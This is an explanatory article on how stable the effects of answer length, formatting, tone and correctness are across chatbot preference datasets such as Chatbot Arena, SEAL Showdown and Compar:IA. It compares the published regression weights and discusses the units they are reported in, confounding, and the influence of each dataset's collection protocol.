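# How stable are the effects of length, style and correctness across human preference datasets?

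## What an attribute weight measures and why it can change

A preference dataset collects judgements about which of two or more chatbot answers is better. Each preference pair in it contains a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer the rater preferred. Companies use these pairs to train language models, and arenas (websites where people compare anonymous chatbots) use them to rank chatbots. The pairs also contain information about raters' tastes, because the answers differ in attributes such as length, use of bold text and lists, tone, factual correctness and agreement with the user. An attribute's weight is the estimated change in an answer's chance of being preferred when it has more of that attribute than the other answer.

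Researchers have published such weights for many datasets. A weight from one dataset supports a general claim about people, such as that they like long answers or bullet points, only if the weight is similar in other datasets. But the datasets have very different collection protocols. A collection protocol is everything that the people who gathered the data fixed beforehand: where the prompts and answers come from, what the interface looks like, what instructions the raters get, who the raters are and what they earn. The main datasets differ a good deal in who rates and what a rater can record.

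| Dataset | Who rates | What a rater records |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | A win for either answer, a tie, or "both bad" |
| SEAL Showdown | Registered users of a company's chat application | Left preferred, right preferred, both good, both bad |
| Compar:IA | Visitors to the French government's arena | A winner or a tie |
| Anthropic HH | Paid crowdworkers | A choice between two answers, on helpfulness or on harmlessness |
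| PRISM | Participants from many countries and backgrounds | Scores that rank up to four models' answers |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in several countries | The best of four answers |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | A grade from 0 to 4 on each of several attributes; in later editions also a direct preference |
| MultiPref | Two experts and two non-experts for each pair | A preference and how strong it is |
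| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, a language model | Numerical scores for four answers |

### From votes to weights

Arenas usually rank chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength, β, and predicts a vote from the difference between two strengths. To find out what an attribute is worth, one adds to that difference whatever distinguishes the two answers themselves:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δf)

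Here Δf is how much more of attribute f answer A has than answer B, and γ_f is the attribute's weight. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73.1% and −1 becomes 26.9%. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Fitting the model means finding the strengths and weights that make the votes people cast most probable.

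*Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, applied this regression to the arena's rankings under the name style control. It covered four attributes: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the answer's Markdown formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression of the same form, with extra terms for loading time and for whether an answer comes from the chatbot the user was already talking to.

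When a regression estimates chatbot strengths and attribute weights together, the length weight comes from pairs in which the length gap between two chatbots differs from their usual gap. If each chatbot always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the regression could not separate length from strength. If the regression leaves out the strengths, the length weight also includes the effect of whatever else the wordier chatbots do well.

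Because the raw γ is hard to interpret, researchers convert it to e^γ, the factor by which the odds of winning change. Most studies first divide each Δf by its standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical size of the gap in that dataset, so they report the change in odds per SD. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted the model to 137,113 French votes from Compar:IA and found that one SD more bold text goes with 19% higher odds of winning, with other formatting held constant. On the arena rating scale, where 400 points means tenfold odds, that equals about 30 points.

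How much an attribute weight changes an answer's chance of winning depends on how evenly matched the two answers are. The same weight raises a 50% chance to 54.3% but a 90% chance to only 91.5%. A dataset full of lopsided matches will therefore show a smaller effect in percentage points than a dataset of close ones, even if the weight is the same in both.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports each attribute's effect as a change in win rate, in percentage points. This is the predicted chance that answer A wins when A shows more of the attribute, minus the chance that A wins when B shows more of it, at equal length. Because the answers are shuffled between A and B, these two chances lie about equally far above and below 50%. A change of +19 points therefore means that the answer with more of the attribute wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%.

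An attribute's weight also depends on which other attributes are in the regression. When LMSYS controlled for Markdown alone, lists had a weight of 0.111, or about 12% higher odds of winning. Adding length to the regression reduced the weight to 0.031, or about 3%, on the same votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar drop in French data, where the effect of headers fell from +22.3% when measured alone to +9.1% when the regression included four other kinds of formatting. They warn against reading either figure as the contribution of headers alone, because attributes that usually occur together share their association with winning. Weights from two datasets can therefore differ only because the regressions included different attributes.

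### Where the attributes come from

Before running a regression, researchers have to measure how much more of an attribute one answer has than the other. The simplest way is to count. Software can count tokens, headers, list items and emoji in millions of answers and give the same result every time, but researchers still have to choose how to use the counts. LMSYS used the number of Markdown elements, whereas *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which applied style control to the Arena-Hard benchmark, used their density. If one answer is twice as long as the other and has twice as much bold text, it has a higher count but the same density, so a weight for the count overlaps more with length.

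How the gap between two answers is scaled matters at least as much. LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, reasoning that 20 extra tokens are trivial in an answer of 500 and large in an answer of 20. This makes the gap 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Zilinskas and colleagues used raw differences, so both gaps are 20. They state that their coefficients therefore can't be compared numerically with those from Chatbot Arena, the other of the two best-known sets of style weights from public arenas, even if the French and international voters have similar preferences.

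Tone and correctness do not lend themselves to counting. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, hand the job to an AI annotator, a language model that reads both answers and picks the one that shows a named trait more, for instance the more polite or the more factually correct one. It can also pick both or neither. The authors then compare its picks with the human votes. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked a single answer. Agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

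κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because the annotator sees the answers in random order, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ equals twice the observed agreement minus one. A trait's strength is κ multiplied by relevance, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The largest strength Findeis and colleagues found in general Chatbot Arena votes was 0.17, for more structured formatting, so small values are normal.

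Strength is κ multiplied by relevance, so it depends on how often the answers in a pair differ on a trait as well as how strongly voters favor that trait. Suppose one trait separates the answers in 90% of pairs, and voters side with it in 60% of those pairs. Its κ is 0.2 and its strength is 0.18. A second trait separates the answers in only 30% of pairs, but voters side with it in 80% of them. Its κ is 0.6, so its strength is also 0.18, even though voters care far more about it.

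Multiplying a change in win rate by how often the attribute occurs should give something close to a strength. This is because, with shuffled answers, the change in win rate equals twice the agreement minus one, which is the same quantity as κ apart from the adjustment for length. In Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues report a change of −31 points for refusing the user's request, with refusals marking 16% of pairs. The product is −0.05, the same strength that Findeis and colleagues report for refusing to answer. The exact match is partly luck, because the two teams used different selections of votes and different definitions of a refusal. Without the conversion, though, a reader could easily conclude from −31 and −0.05 that the two papers disagree.

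Both counting and annotation require someone to think of the attribute first. Findeis and colleagues work mainly from a hand-made list of traits, but they also offer the procedure from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) as an alternative. In that procedure, a language model looks at individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the votes, software clusters near-duplicates, and the fewer principles that remain are those that best reproduce the votes. Movva and colleagues use a more statistical method for the same purpose, in three steps.

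The method starts with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and subtracts the embedding of answer B from that of answer A. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from a set of features. Each dataset has 32 features, and the network can use only about four of them for any one pair. At this stage the features have no names, and the human labels have not been used.

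Next, a language model reads five pairs with extreme values on a feature and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". To test the description, another language model uses it alone to judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs fits it better. Features whose values do not correlate significantly with these judgements are discarded, which leaves about 20 of the 32 on average.

The method uses the votes only after filtering the features. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how strongly it predicts the rater's choice, controlling for the difference in word count. This regression doesn't account for chatbot strength, so a feature that is more common in good chatbots' responses will look more popular than it would under style control.

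A reward model is a network trained to predict preferences directly. Averaged over the datasets, predictions from the named attributes achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On Anthropic HH they achieved only 30%, so the attributes listed for that dataset leave most of the predictable part of the raters' behaviour unexplained.

All of these methods can measure length, and almost all can measure formatting. Correctness is harder to measure because it cannot be counted. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate the votes there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Feedback Forensics includes a trait for factual correctness, but the trait records a language model's judgment of which answer is more correct. There is therefore less evidence about correctness than about style,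 and the model's judgments add another possible source of error.

### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer A, answer B | prompt) × Pr(label | answer A, answer B, prompt)

A comparison in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, answers from one or more models, and a rater's choice between them. When people speak of human preferences, they mean how a person would choose between two given answers to a given prompt. An attribute weight summarizes these choices in one number, averaged over the prompts and answers in the dataset. If raters like headings in travel plans but dislike them in poems, the weight of headings depends on the mix of travel plans and poems. The weight can therefore differ between datasets even if no rater would judge any pair differently.

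The middle factor can even determine whether a preference is visible at all. Suppose that some raters favour secular values and others traditional ones, but the two answers in every pair are either both secular or both traditional. Collecting more votes then can't show which values the raters favour. Movva and colleagues call an attribute a measurable preference if the paired answers differ on it, and an expressed preference if it predicts the raters' choices. Measurable preferences depend on the prompts and the response pool, which is the set of models and sampling settings that supplied the answers. Researchers can therefore list them before collecting any votes.

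A weight near zero is evidence that annotators are indifferent to an attribute if the margin of error is narrow and answers in the dataset often differ on that attribute. If answers hardly ever differ on it, the estimated weight will be too imprecise to mean much, and a strength will be close to zero by construction. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers in PRISM differ mostly in tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differ in topic and content.

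### What it means for a weight to hold

Whether an effect counts as "stable" depends on the standard used. The least demanding standard is that the effect has the same sign in both datasets, for example that longer answers win more often than they lose in each. A stricter standard is that the effects keep their rank order, so that if length has a larger effect than bold text in one dataset, it also does in the other. Stability of size means that the weights, expressed in a common unit, agree up to sampling error. Someone who wants to use the data may care most about prediction, which is tested by fitting a model to one dataset and measuring how well it predicts the votes in another.

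As a small example, *RSI Arena* (2026) gives style weights for two stages of voting, fitted as in Chatbot Arena, alongside the values LMSYS published in 2024. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Votes | Weight of length | Weight of bold text | Weight of headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stage 1 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) |
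| Stage 2 | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |

All three estimates for length are positive, but the size of the estimate more than doubles between the stages. The order of the attributes also changes: bold text has the largest weight of the three in stage 1 and the smallest in stage 2. Sampling error could explain all of these differences, because the intervals for the two stages overlap for every attribute and the Chatbot Arena value for length lies inside both. It is the first explanation to rule out when two datasets seem to disagree, though it is less plausible for large arenas, where the intervals are much narrower.

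A model can predict votes in a new dataset well even when the sizes of the weights have changed greatly, so prediction is not simply the strictest of these tests. If every weight in the second dataset, including the chatbots' strengths, were exactly double its value in the first, the old model would still name the same winner in each pair as a new one. The old model can also predict poorly even though all the signs hold, because votes in the new dataset depend on an attribute that never varied in the old one.

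### Different weights from the same raters

An attribute's weight can change a lot even when the raters stay the same. Suppose that in every dataset, 100 extra tokens add 0.1 to the log-odds that an answer wins. One team collects votes on answers from similar chatbots, and the length gaps have a standard deviation (SD) of 100 tokens. Its weight is 0.1 per SD, so it reports that length raises the odds of winning by 10.5% per SD (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). Another team pairs terse chatbots with wordy ones, which makes the SD 400 tokens. Its weight is 0.4 per SD, so it reports an increase of 49% (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

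The weight per token is the same in both datasets, but the weights per SD make the second group of raters look nearly five times as fond of long answers. The rank order of attributes can change as well. If bold text is worth +20% per SD in both datasets, it would have a larger effect than length in one and a smaller effect in the other. The sign of the length effect stays the same, and predictions still hold in the other dataset if they use the weight per token rather than the weight per SD. This instability is harmless once noticed, because dividing each log-odds weight by its SD gives 0.001 per token in both cases. That only works for papers that report the SD, and the SD itself depends on choices in the analysis. For example, Zilinskas and colleagues cap each gap at the 1st and 99th percentiles before standardising in their joint model of formatting, length and language, so that a few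 unusual pairs do not dominate, but they do not do this in their formatting-only model.

In the other case, which is worse, raters care only about correctness. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and correctness adds 1 to the log-odds of winning, so the correct answer wins 73.1% of the time. The response pool varies. If the longer answer is correct in 75% of pairs, perhaps because the better chatbots also explain more, it wins 0.75 × 73.1% + 0.25 × 26.9% = 61.6% of the time. If it is correct in half the pairs, it wins 50% of the time. If it is correct in only 25%, perhaps because the weaker chatbots ramble, it wins 38.4% of the time.

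An analyst who measures only length would find a preference for long answers in the first of these pools, no preference in the second and a preference for short answers in the third, with strengths of 0.23, 0 and −0.23. Converting units cannot reconcile these results because their signs differ. The rule "the longer answer wins", learned in the first pool, is right 61.6% of the time there but only 38.4% of the time in the third, where longer answers are mostly incorrect. The rule "the correct answer wins" is right 73.1% of the time in all three pools.

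Real data surely contain milder versions of this. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. It said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself. The operators of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gave a similar warning about their later control for sentiment, since a positive tone may go with better answers. Movva and colleagues likewise claim only that their features correlate with raters' choices, not that the features cause them.

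Adding correctness to the regression beside length fully removes the spurious effect of length only if correctness is measured perfectly. In the invented case, a perfect measure reduces the weight of length to zero in all three pools. Suppose instead that an AI annotator identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. In the pool where longer answers are mostly correct, controlling for the annotator's verdicts reduces the longer answer's advantage in log-odds only from 0.47 to 0.35, so about three quarters of the spurious effect remains. With an annotator that is right 90% of the time, just under half would remain.

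## Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown: the same vote in two interfaces

Users vote in almost the same way on Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown. They read two answers from unnamed chatbots side by side and choose the better one or declare a draw. But the two sites attract different people, show the comparison at different moments and pair the answers differently. If the weights of length and formatting depended strongly on such details, those weights should already differ between the two sites.

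Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly drawn chatbots answer it. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both, and the site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. Registration is optional, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. AI companies pay for evaluations, but voters work for free, according to Sacra's market-research note *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*. Voters therefore lose no money if they skim the answers.

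*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper, analysed 241,768 of these votes, cast from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. About half concern English conversations, in which voters picked a winner 68% of the time, declared a tie 17% of the time and called both answers bad the rest of the time. Coding and mathematics make up 21% of the English votes, well above their share among ChatGPT users. Caoui warns that many visitors are researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice differences in quality or formatting that other people would miss.

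### The published weights for style and tone

LMSYS published style weights from Chatbot Arena in August 2024. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. The first column of weights below comes from regressions that controlled for length alone or Markdown alone.

| Attribute | LMSYS, length or Markdown alone | LMSYS, both together | Chen and colleagues, with emoji and tone |
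|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |

The weight of 0.249 for length means that an answer one unit longer has 28% higher odds of winning, so it wins 56% of the time when the two chatbots are equally strong. One unit more of lists, headers and bold text together adds only 0.074, or about 8% higher odds. Adding Markdown to the regression lowers the weight of length by just 7%, whereas adding length lowers the weight of bold text by two thirds. Much of the apparent preference for bold text was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain it, or for something else those answers share.

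The 2025 weights are close to those of 2024. Length still has by far the largest weight, and no weight changes by more than about 0.01, though headers and lists swap ranks. Neither post gives margins of error, so the swap may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also don't state which votes they used. If they included the older votes, some of the agreement comes from the shared data.

LMSYS's scaling divides the difference between two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, then normalises the result. Answers often contain no headers or bold text. If one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, the ratio before normalisation is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, the largest possible value, and fifty bold phrases against none also give 1. The Markdown weights therefore depend heavily on whether an answer has any formatting of a given kind, and they don't show how much formatting voters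 like.

To measure tone, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five categories while ignoring what the user wrote. Very positive answers have a weight of 0.029 and positive ones 0.015, compared with −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Removing length and formatting from the regression raises the weight of very positive answers to 0.042.

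The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.56, while the two tone weights differ by only 0.05. Part of this gap may come from scaling, which Chen and colleagues do not explain for the tone categories. But a raw win rate also includes the effects of everything else that cheerful answers share. In Caoui's data, answers became longer and more cheerful between 2024 and 2025, so a cheerful answer is more likely to come from a recent chatbot.

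Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative answers 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from requests such as "roast me", where the user wants an insult. A single weight for tone averages such requests with all the others.

Small weights can still reorder a leaderboard when the ratings are close, so a style-controlled ranking is only as reliable as the weights used to produce it. Five chatbots tied for sixth place in LMSYS's ranking before style control. Afterwards they ranked 4, 6, 9, 11 and 18, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet highest and Grok-2-mini lowest.

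### Formatting and refusals at equal length

LMSYS and Chen and colleagues chose their attributes in advance. Movva and colleagues let their method find the attributes, and they report larger effects from the same arena. At equal length, the answer with more headings, lists and bold text gains 19 points of win rate, and this feature occurs in 45% of pairs. Refusals lose 31 points, and answers that avoid sexual or intimate content lose 14.

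In log-odds, the 19 points come to 0.38, about five times the effect of one more unit of all three Markdown elements in LMSYS's regression. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because Movva and colleagues compare pairs in which one answer is noticeably more formatted with pairs in which the other one is, while LMSYS's unit is a normalised gap. Movva and colleagues also don't control for the chatbots' strengths, so some of the effect they attribute to formatting may come from those strengths.

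The prompts differ too, since Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers. Coding and mathematics alone make up a fifth of the English votes in Caoui's sample. Movva and colleagues' +19 therefore applies only to prompts where a voter can't simply pick the answer that works. It doesn't measure the weight of formatting in all Chatbot Arena votes or show that formatting beats correctness there.

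The formatting effect multiplied by its prevalence is 0.09, about half the strength of 0.17 that Findeis and colleagues measured for structured formatting. They do not hold length constant, and since structured answers tend to be long, length probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one chatbot had correctly declined a toxic request, while the other had often complied. In those pairs, at least, voters were not penalizing a chatbot for refusing a harmless request. The feature also covers more than explicit refusals, since it marks 16% of pairs while a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The effect of avoiding sexual content did not change when the researchers dropped every pair with an explicit refusal, so it isn't just the effect of refusing. Both effects depend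 on visitors typing such requests into a public website, so a dataset without those prompts could hardly show them.

### How far tastes vary within one arena

LMSYS's regression gives each attribute one weight for all voters and all prompts. Caoui's demand model, of a kind economists use to study how people choose among products, lets the weights vary. The value of an answer to a user, its utility, is

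U = β·(attributes of the answer) + λ·(attributes of the chatbot) + ξ + ε

The answer's attributes are its length, formatting, readability and tone. The chatbot's attributes include its benchmark scores, whether it is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) and how much text it can process at once. ξ stands for the chatbot's remaining quality and ε for chance. A user votes for the answer with the higher utility, or for "both bad" if neither answer's utility reaches a threshold. The model leaves out ties. In its full version, β and λ depend on the individual user and on the prompt, which Caoui summarises in three numbers computed from its embedding.

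Caoui first fitted simpler versions of the model to the same 85,257 votes, which shows how the average weights change as the model becomes more flexible. Length and bold text are measured in standard deviations, tone is relative to neutral, and the benchmark weight is for 10 points on a 100-point index.

| Attribute | One weight for everybody | Weights vary by user | Weights vary by user and prompt |
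|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Bold text | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Positive tone | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Negative tone | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.34 |
| Benchmark score | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The weight of benchmark scores hardly changes, but the weight of length grows eightfold, even though all three versions use the same votes, voters and definition of length, and allow for differences in strength between chatbots. This is probably because a single weight has to fit both people who like long answers and people who dislike them, and pairs with huge length gaps then pull it towards zero. In the full model, users' tastes for length have an SD of 1.10 around the average of 0.69. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about a quarter of users prefer the shorter answer to a typical prompt.

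That estimate rests on little evidence about each individual, because a user identifier in the 2025 votes lasts for only one session and covers 1.2 votes on average. Still, the table shows that when two teams' estimates of the length effect differ by a factor of five across datasets, the teams may simply have fitted different models.

Preferences also depend on the task. In information-seeking prompts, including a table adds 0.41 to an answer's utility on average, enough to win 60% of the time against an otherwise equal answer, but in writing tasks it subtracts 0.11. A positive tone helps in casual conversation (0.18) and hurts a little in coding (−0.10). Greater length and higher overall benchmark scores help in every category. Caoui finds that preferences for formatting and tone vary more between users than between prompts, while preferences for benchmark scores vary more between prompts.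 Replacing the voters should therefore change the style weights more than replacing the prompts would, at least within the range of people and prompts that Chatbot Arena attracts.

Caoui then used the model to explain why users were better off in July 2025 than a year earlier. The estimated value of chatbots to users rose by 38% if they picked the best chatbot for every prompt, and by 54% if they stayed with one company. For the average user, gains in chatbot intelligence (benchmark scores, reasoning and the amount of text a chatbot can process) explain 61% of the increase. The share is 71% for coding and 68% for mathematics. Tone, readability and formatting explain 44% to 47% of the increase for practical guidance, such as how-to advice.

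The 61% is a share of one year's improvement, not the share of a vote that depends on correctness. It therefore depends on how much the chatbots changed as well as on what users value. If the companies had improved only tone that year, the share would be close to zero with exactly the same users. Caoui also treats intelligence as an attribute of the chatbot and did not check whether any particular answer was right. The main calculation counts length as style, although Caoui notes that long answers may win because they are more complete.

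The differences between tasks matter more than the overall 61% for the stability of attribute weights, because they are evidence from real votes that an average weight depends partly on a dataset's mix of tasks.

The answers also changed between the two periods. Their average length grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the average number of bold passages from 6 to 18. The SD of answer length rose from 907 to 1,393 tokens, so if voters had valued each extra token as before, the weight of length per SD would have risen by about 50%.

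### A comparison in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI, a company that sells human annotation to AI developers, opened its own arena in September 2025. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), registered users chat with a model of their choice in the company's application, which occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from that model and one from a rival. They can skip the comparison, but only before they see the answers. Both answers appear word by word at the same time, without the models' names. After the vote, the application reveals the names, continues the conversation with the winning answer and suggests switching to the winner.

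In Chatbot Arena both chatbots start with a new conversation, but in SEAL Showdown one of them has often written part of the conversation already, in a tone and format that the user may have grown used to. Scale AI controls for this advantage but doesn't publish its size. The user also continues with the winning answer, so the vote has a small consequence. Because users decide in advance whether to skip, they can't avoid only the difficult choices, though busy users may still skip more often than idle ones.

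Scale AI verifies its users and limits each to one account. Their median age is 31, and 89% have at least some college education. People with fewer than 20 votes account for 95% of all votes, so a few frequent voters can't dominate the results.

SEAL Showdown's prompts are mostly conversational, and most need no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. The shares are similar in Chatbot Arena's English votes from 2025, where Caoui classified 13.1% as coding and 4.1% as mathematics. The categories don't match exactly, and Scale AI counts all languages, but the share of technical prompts probably explains little of any difference between the two arenas.

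Length has a large effect in the raw votes. An answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens longer. If it makes no difference which answer is on the left, about 13% of these comparisons end in a draw and the longer answer wins 77% of the rest.

These win rates partly reflect the strength of the chatbots that write long answers. Gemini models wrote the longest answers in SEAL Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth after style control.

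Caoui's estimates allow a rough comparison with Chatbot Arena, where 2,000 tokens are about 1.7 SD of answer length. If the model gives length the same weight for every user, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one has a 54% chance of being chosen. In the full model, a user with average tastes and a typical prompt would choose the longer answer 76% of the time. Whether the two arenas seem to agree about length therefore depends on which version of the model one uses for Chatbot Arena.

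Scale AI also fitted a regression with style control and reports that longer answers, richer formatting and longer loading times all go with more wins. The signs for length and formatting match those from Chatbot Arena, but the sizes can't be compared because Scale AI publishes no coefficients. The units also differ. Scale AI uses the plain difference in the number of Markdown elements, so a difference of fifty elements counts fifty times as much as a difference of one.

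Nobody outside Scale AI can recalculate the weights, because the company withholds the votes. It promises not to give outside parties the data behind its rankings, or similar data from the previous 60 days, so that developers can't tune their models to the leaderboard. This is a sensible reason, but it means readers have to rely on the analysis of a company with a commercial interest in preference data.

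Scale AI acknowledges that its regression may omit attributes that explain the apparent effects of style. It also notes that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned text without Markdown when called through the API. Scale AI left this text as it was, and both models ranked low. Controlling for Markdown alone moves o3 from ninth place to fifth. Users of OpenAI's own application might have seen better-formatted answers from the same model, so part of the apparent difference between chatbots may come from how Scale AI connected to them.

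### Attributes that voters can see

Surprisingly, slower answers win more often in SEAL Showdown, even after the regression accounts for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured attribute could explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moves Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

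Caoui reaches the opposite conclusion about Chatbot Arena. At equal benchmark scores, reasoning models have a weight of −0.37. Caoui attributes this to their slowness, but the Chatbot Arena data contain no response times, so the explanation is a guess, and the SEAL result makes it less convincing. Perhaps the benchmark scores of reasoning models overstate how good their everyday answers are. That would fit another SEAL Showdown finding, that Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones.

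A preference can be measured only if the interface lets raters notice how the answers differ. Loading time, for example, can't affect a vote if the rater receives two finished answers at once, even if that rater hates waiting. The effect of formatting also depends on the display, because Scale AI's application turns Markdown into headings and bold type, whereas a plain-text window would show number signs and asterisks.

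Citations are a good test of this because datasets display them differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found only two suitable collections of human votes on scientific answers with citations. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons, in which 102 researchers judged answers from 23 models. ResearchQA supplied 169, in which 31 annotators with or pursuing doctorates judged answers from the same two models each time.

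SciArena's answers cite sources by author and year, so Hou and colleagues could test whether raters prefer recent work, and they found no significant preference. ResearchQA's citations show no dates, and the researchers left this attribute out. Its answers cite sources by number, and sometimes a number has no entry in the reference list or an entry has no matching number in the answer. One SD more of these mismatches lowers an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. SciArena's citation format has no equivalent mismatch to test.

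Two citation attributes, the number of citations and their diversity, were measurable in both datasets. Hou and colleagues calculate diversity as the entropy of the sources, so four citations of one paper score 0 and four citations of four different papers score 2. The figures below are percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning when an attribute increases by one SD. They are not on the same scale as Movva and colleagues' changes in win rate.

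| Attribute | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

In both datasets, raters favoured varied sources and disliked long strings of references. The effect sizes differ, and length has no clear effect in one dataset but the largest effect in the other. Hou and colleagues suspect this is due to differences in the annotators, the data collection and the answers. The regression for SciArena also accounts for which model wrote each answer, while the one for ResearchQA does not, so the length effect in ResearchQA may include a difference in quality between the two models.

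Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four language models acting as judges, which, unlike the human annotators, could not open the cited sources. In ResearchQA, the judges showed no penalty for mismatched citations comparable to the human one, although the mismatches were in the text they were given. But all four judges were less likely to choose an answer when the researchers altered its reference list by replacing publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words in titles.

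## Compar:IA: how weights vary by task and conversation length in one arena

Chatbot Arena's single weight for each attribute hides differences between tasks and between voters, and Caoui needed a complicated model to find them. Compar:IA, the French government's arena, allows simpler comparisons. Its operators release the votes, and Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to them many times, varying the attributes, tasks or conversation lengths. All the votes come from one website, so differences between websites can't explain why the weights change.

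The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA in October 2024 to teach the public about chatbots and collect preference data in French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the site's operators, describes the site. Voting works much as it does in Chatbot Arena, and fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggested prompts. Visitors need no account and earn no money or badges. After the vote, the site also estimates the energy the answers used, which rises with their length. Regular visitors might learn to see long answers as wasteful, but nobody can test this because the data don't show which votes come from the same person.

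The site doesn't ask visitors about their age, education or occupation. Schools and universities use it widely, and the two most common subjects, natural science and education, together make up 32% of the total. In some workshops, participants discuss the answers as a group. If they then vote alike, margins of error that treat every vote as independent are too narrow. To check this, Zilinskas and colleagues resampled whole weeks of votes, which keeps such groups together. The margins hardly changed, so the problem is probably small, although this check can't fully account for people who return week after week.

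Compar:IA's responses come from an unusually broad range of chatbots. The June 2026 ranking in its *From votes to a leaderboard* lists 112, and those of known size range from 3.8 billion to 1,600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In 72% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the site chose the two chatbots at random. Users picked the pair themselves in 19%, and the rest came from modes that pair a large model with a small one, or two small models with each other.

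### Reconstructing what the voter had seen

The July 2026 release contains 641,277 conversation turns. Zilinskas and colleagues kept the French conversations in which a user picked a winner, and used only the last vote when a user voted more than once in a conversation. This left 137,293 votes, of which 137,113 involve the 116 chatbots with at least 100 votes each.

In 11.2% of these conversations, the user continued after voting. If someone votes after one answer and then asks four more questions, token totals for the whole conversation cover five answers from each chatbot, although the voter had seen only one from each when voting. The researchers therefore counted length and formatting only up to the vote. They also removed the reasoning models' preliminary working wherever tags marked it.

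If the user voted after several turns, the counts cover all the answers up to the vote. Small differences between the two chatbots' answers can therefore add up to a large gap in length or bold text over a long conversation.

### One weight in several regressions

The weight of bold text depends heavily on what else the regression includes. All but the last of these regressions include the chatbots' strengths.

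| Regression | Change in odds per SD of bold text |
|---|---|
| Bold text alone | +27.0% |
| With headers, lists, code blocks and emoji | +19.0% |
| The same, using only votes with every measurement | +20.4% |
| With length and language as well | +11.0% |
| With length and language, but without chatbot strengths | +29.1% |

Some answers lack a language measurement, so the regression with length and language uses only 127,092 votes. On those same votes, adding length and language reduces the effect of bold text from +20.4% to +11.0%, so the missing votes don't explain the drop. Between evenly matched chatbots, one SD more bold text would mean winning 54.6% of the time without length and language in the regression, and 52.6% with them.

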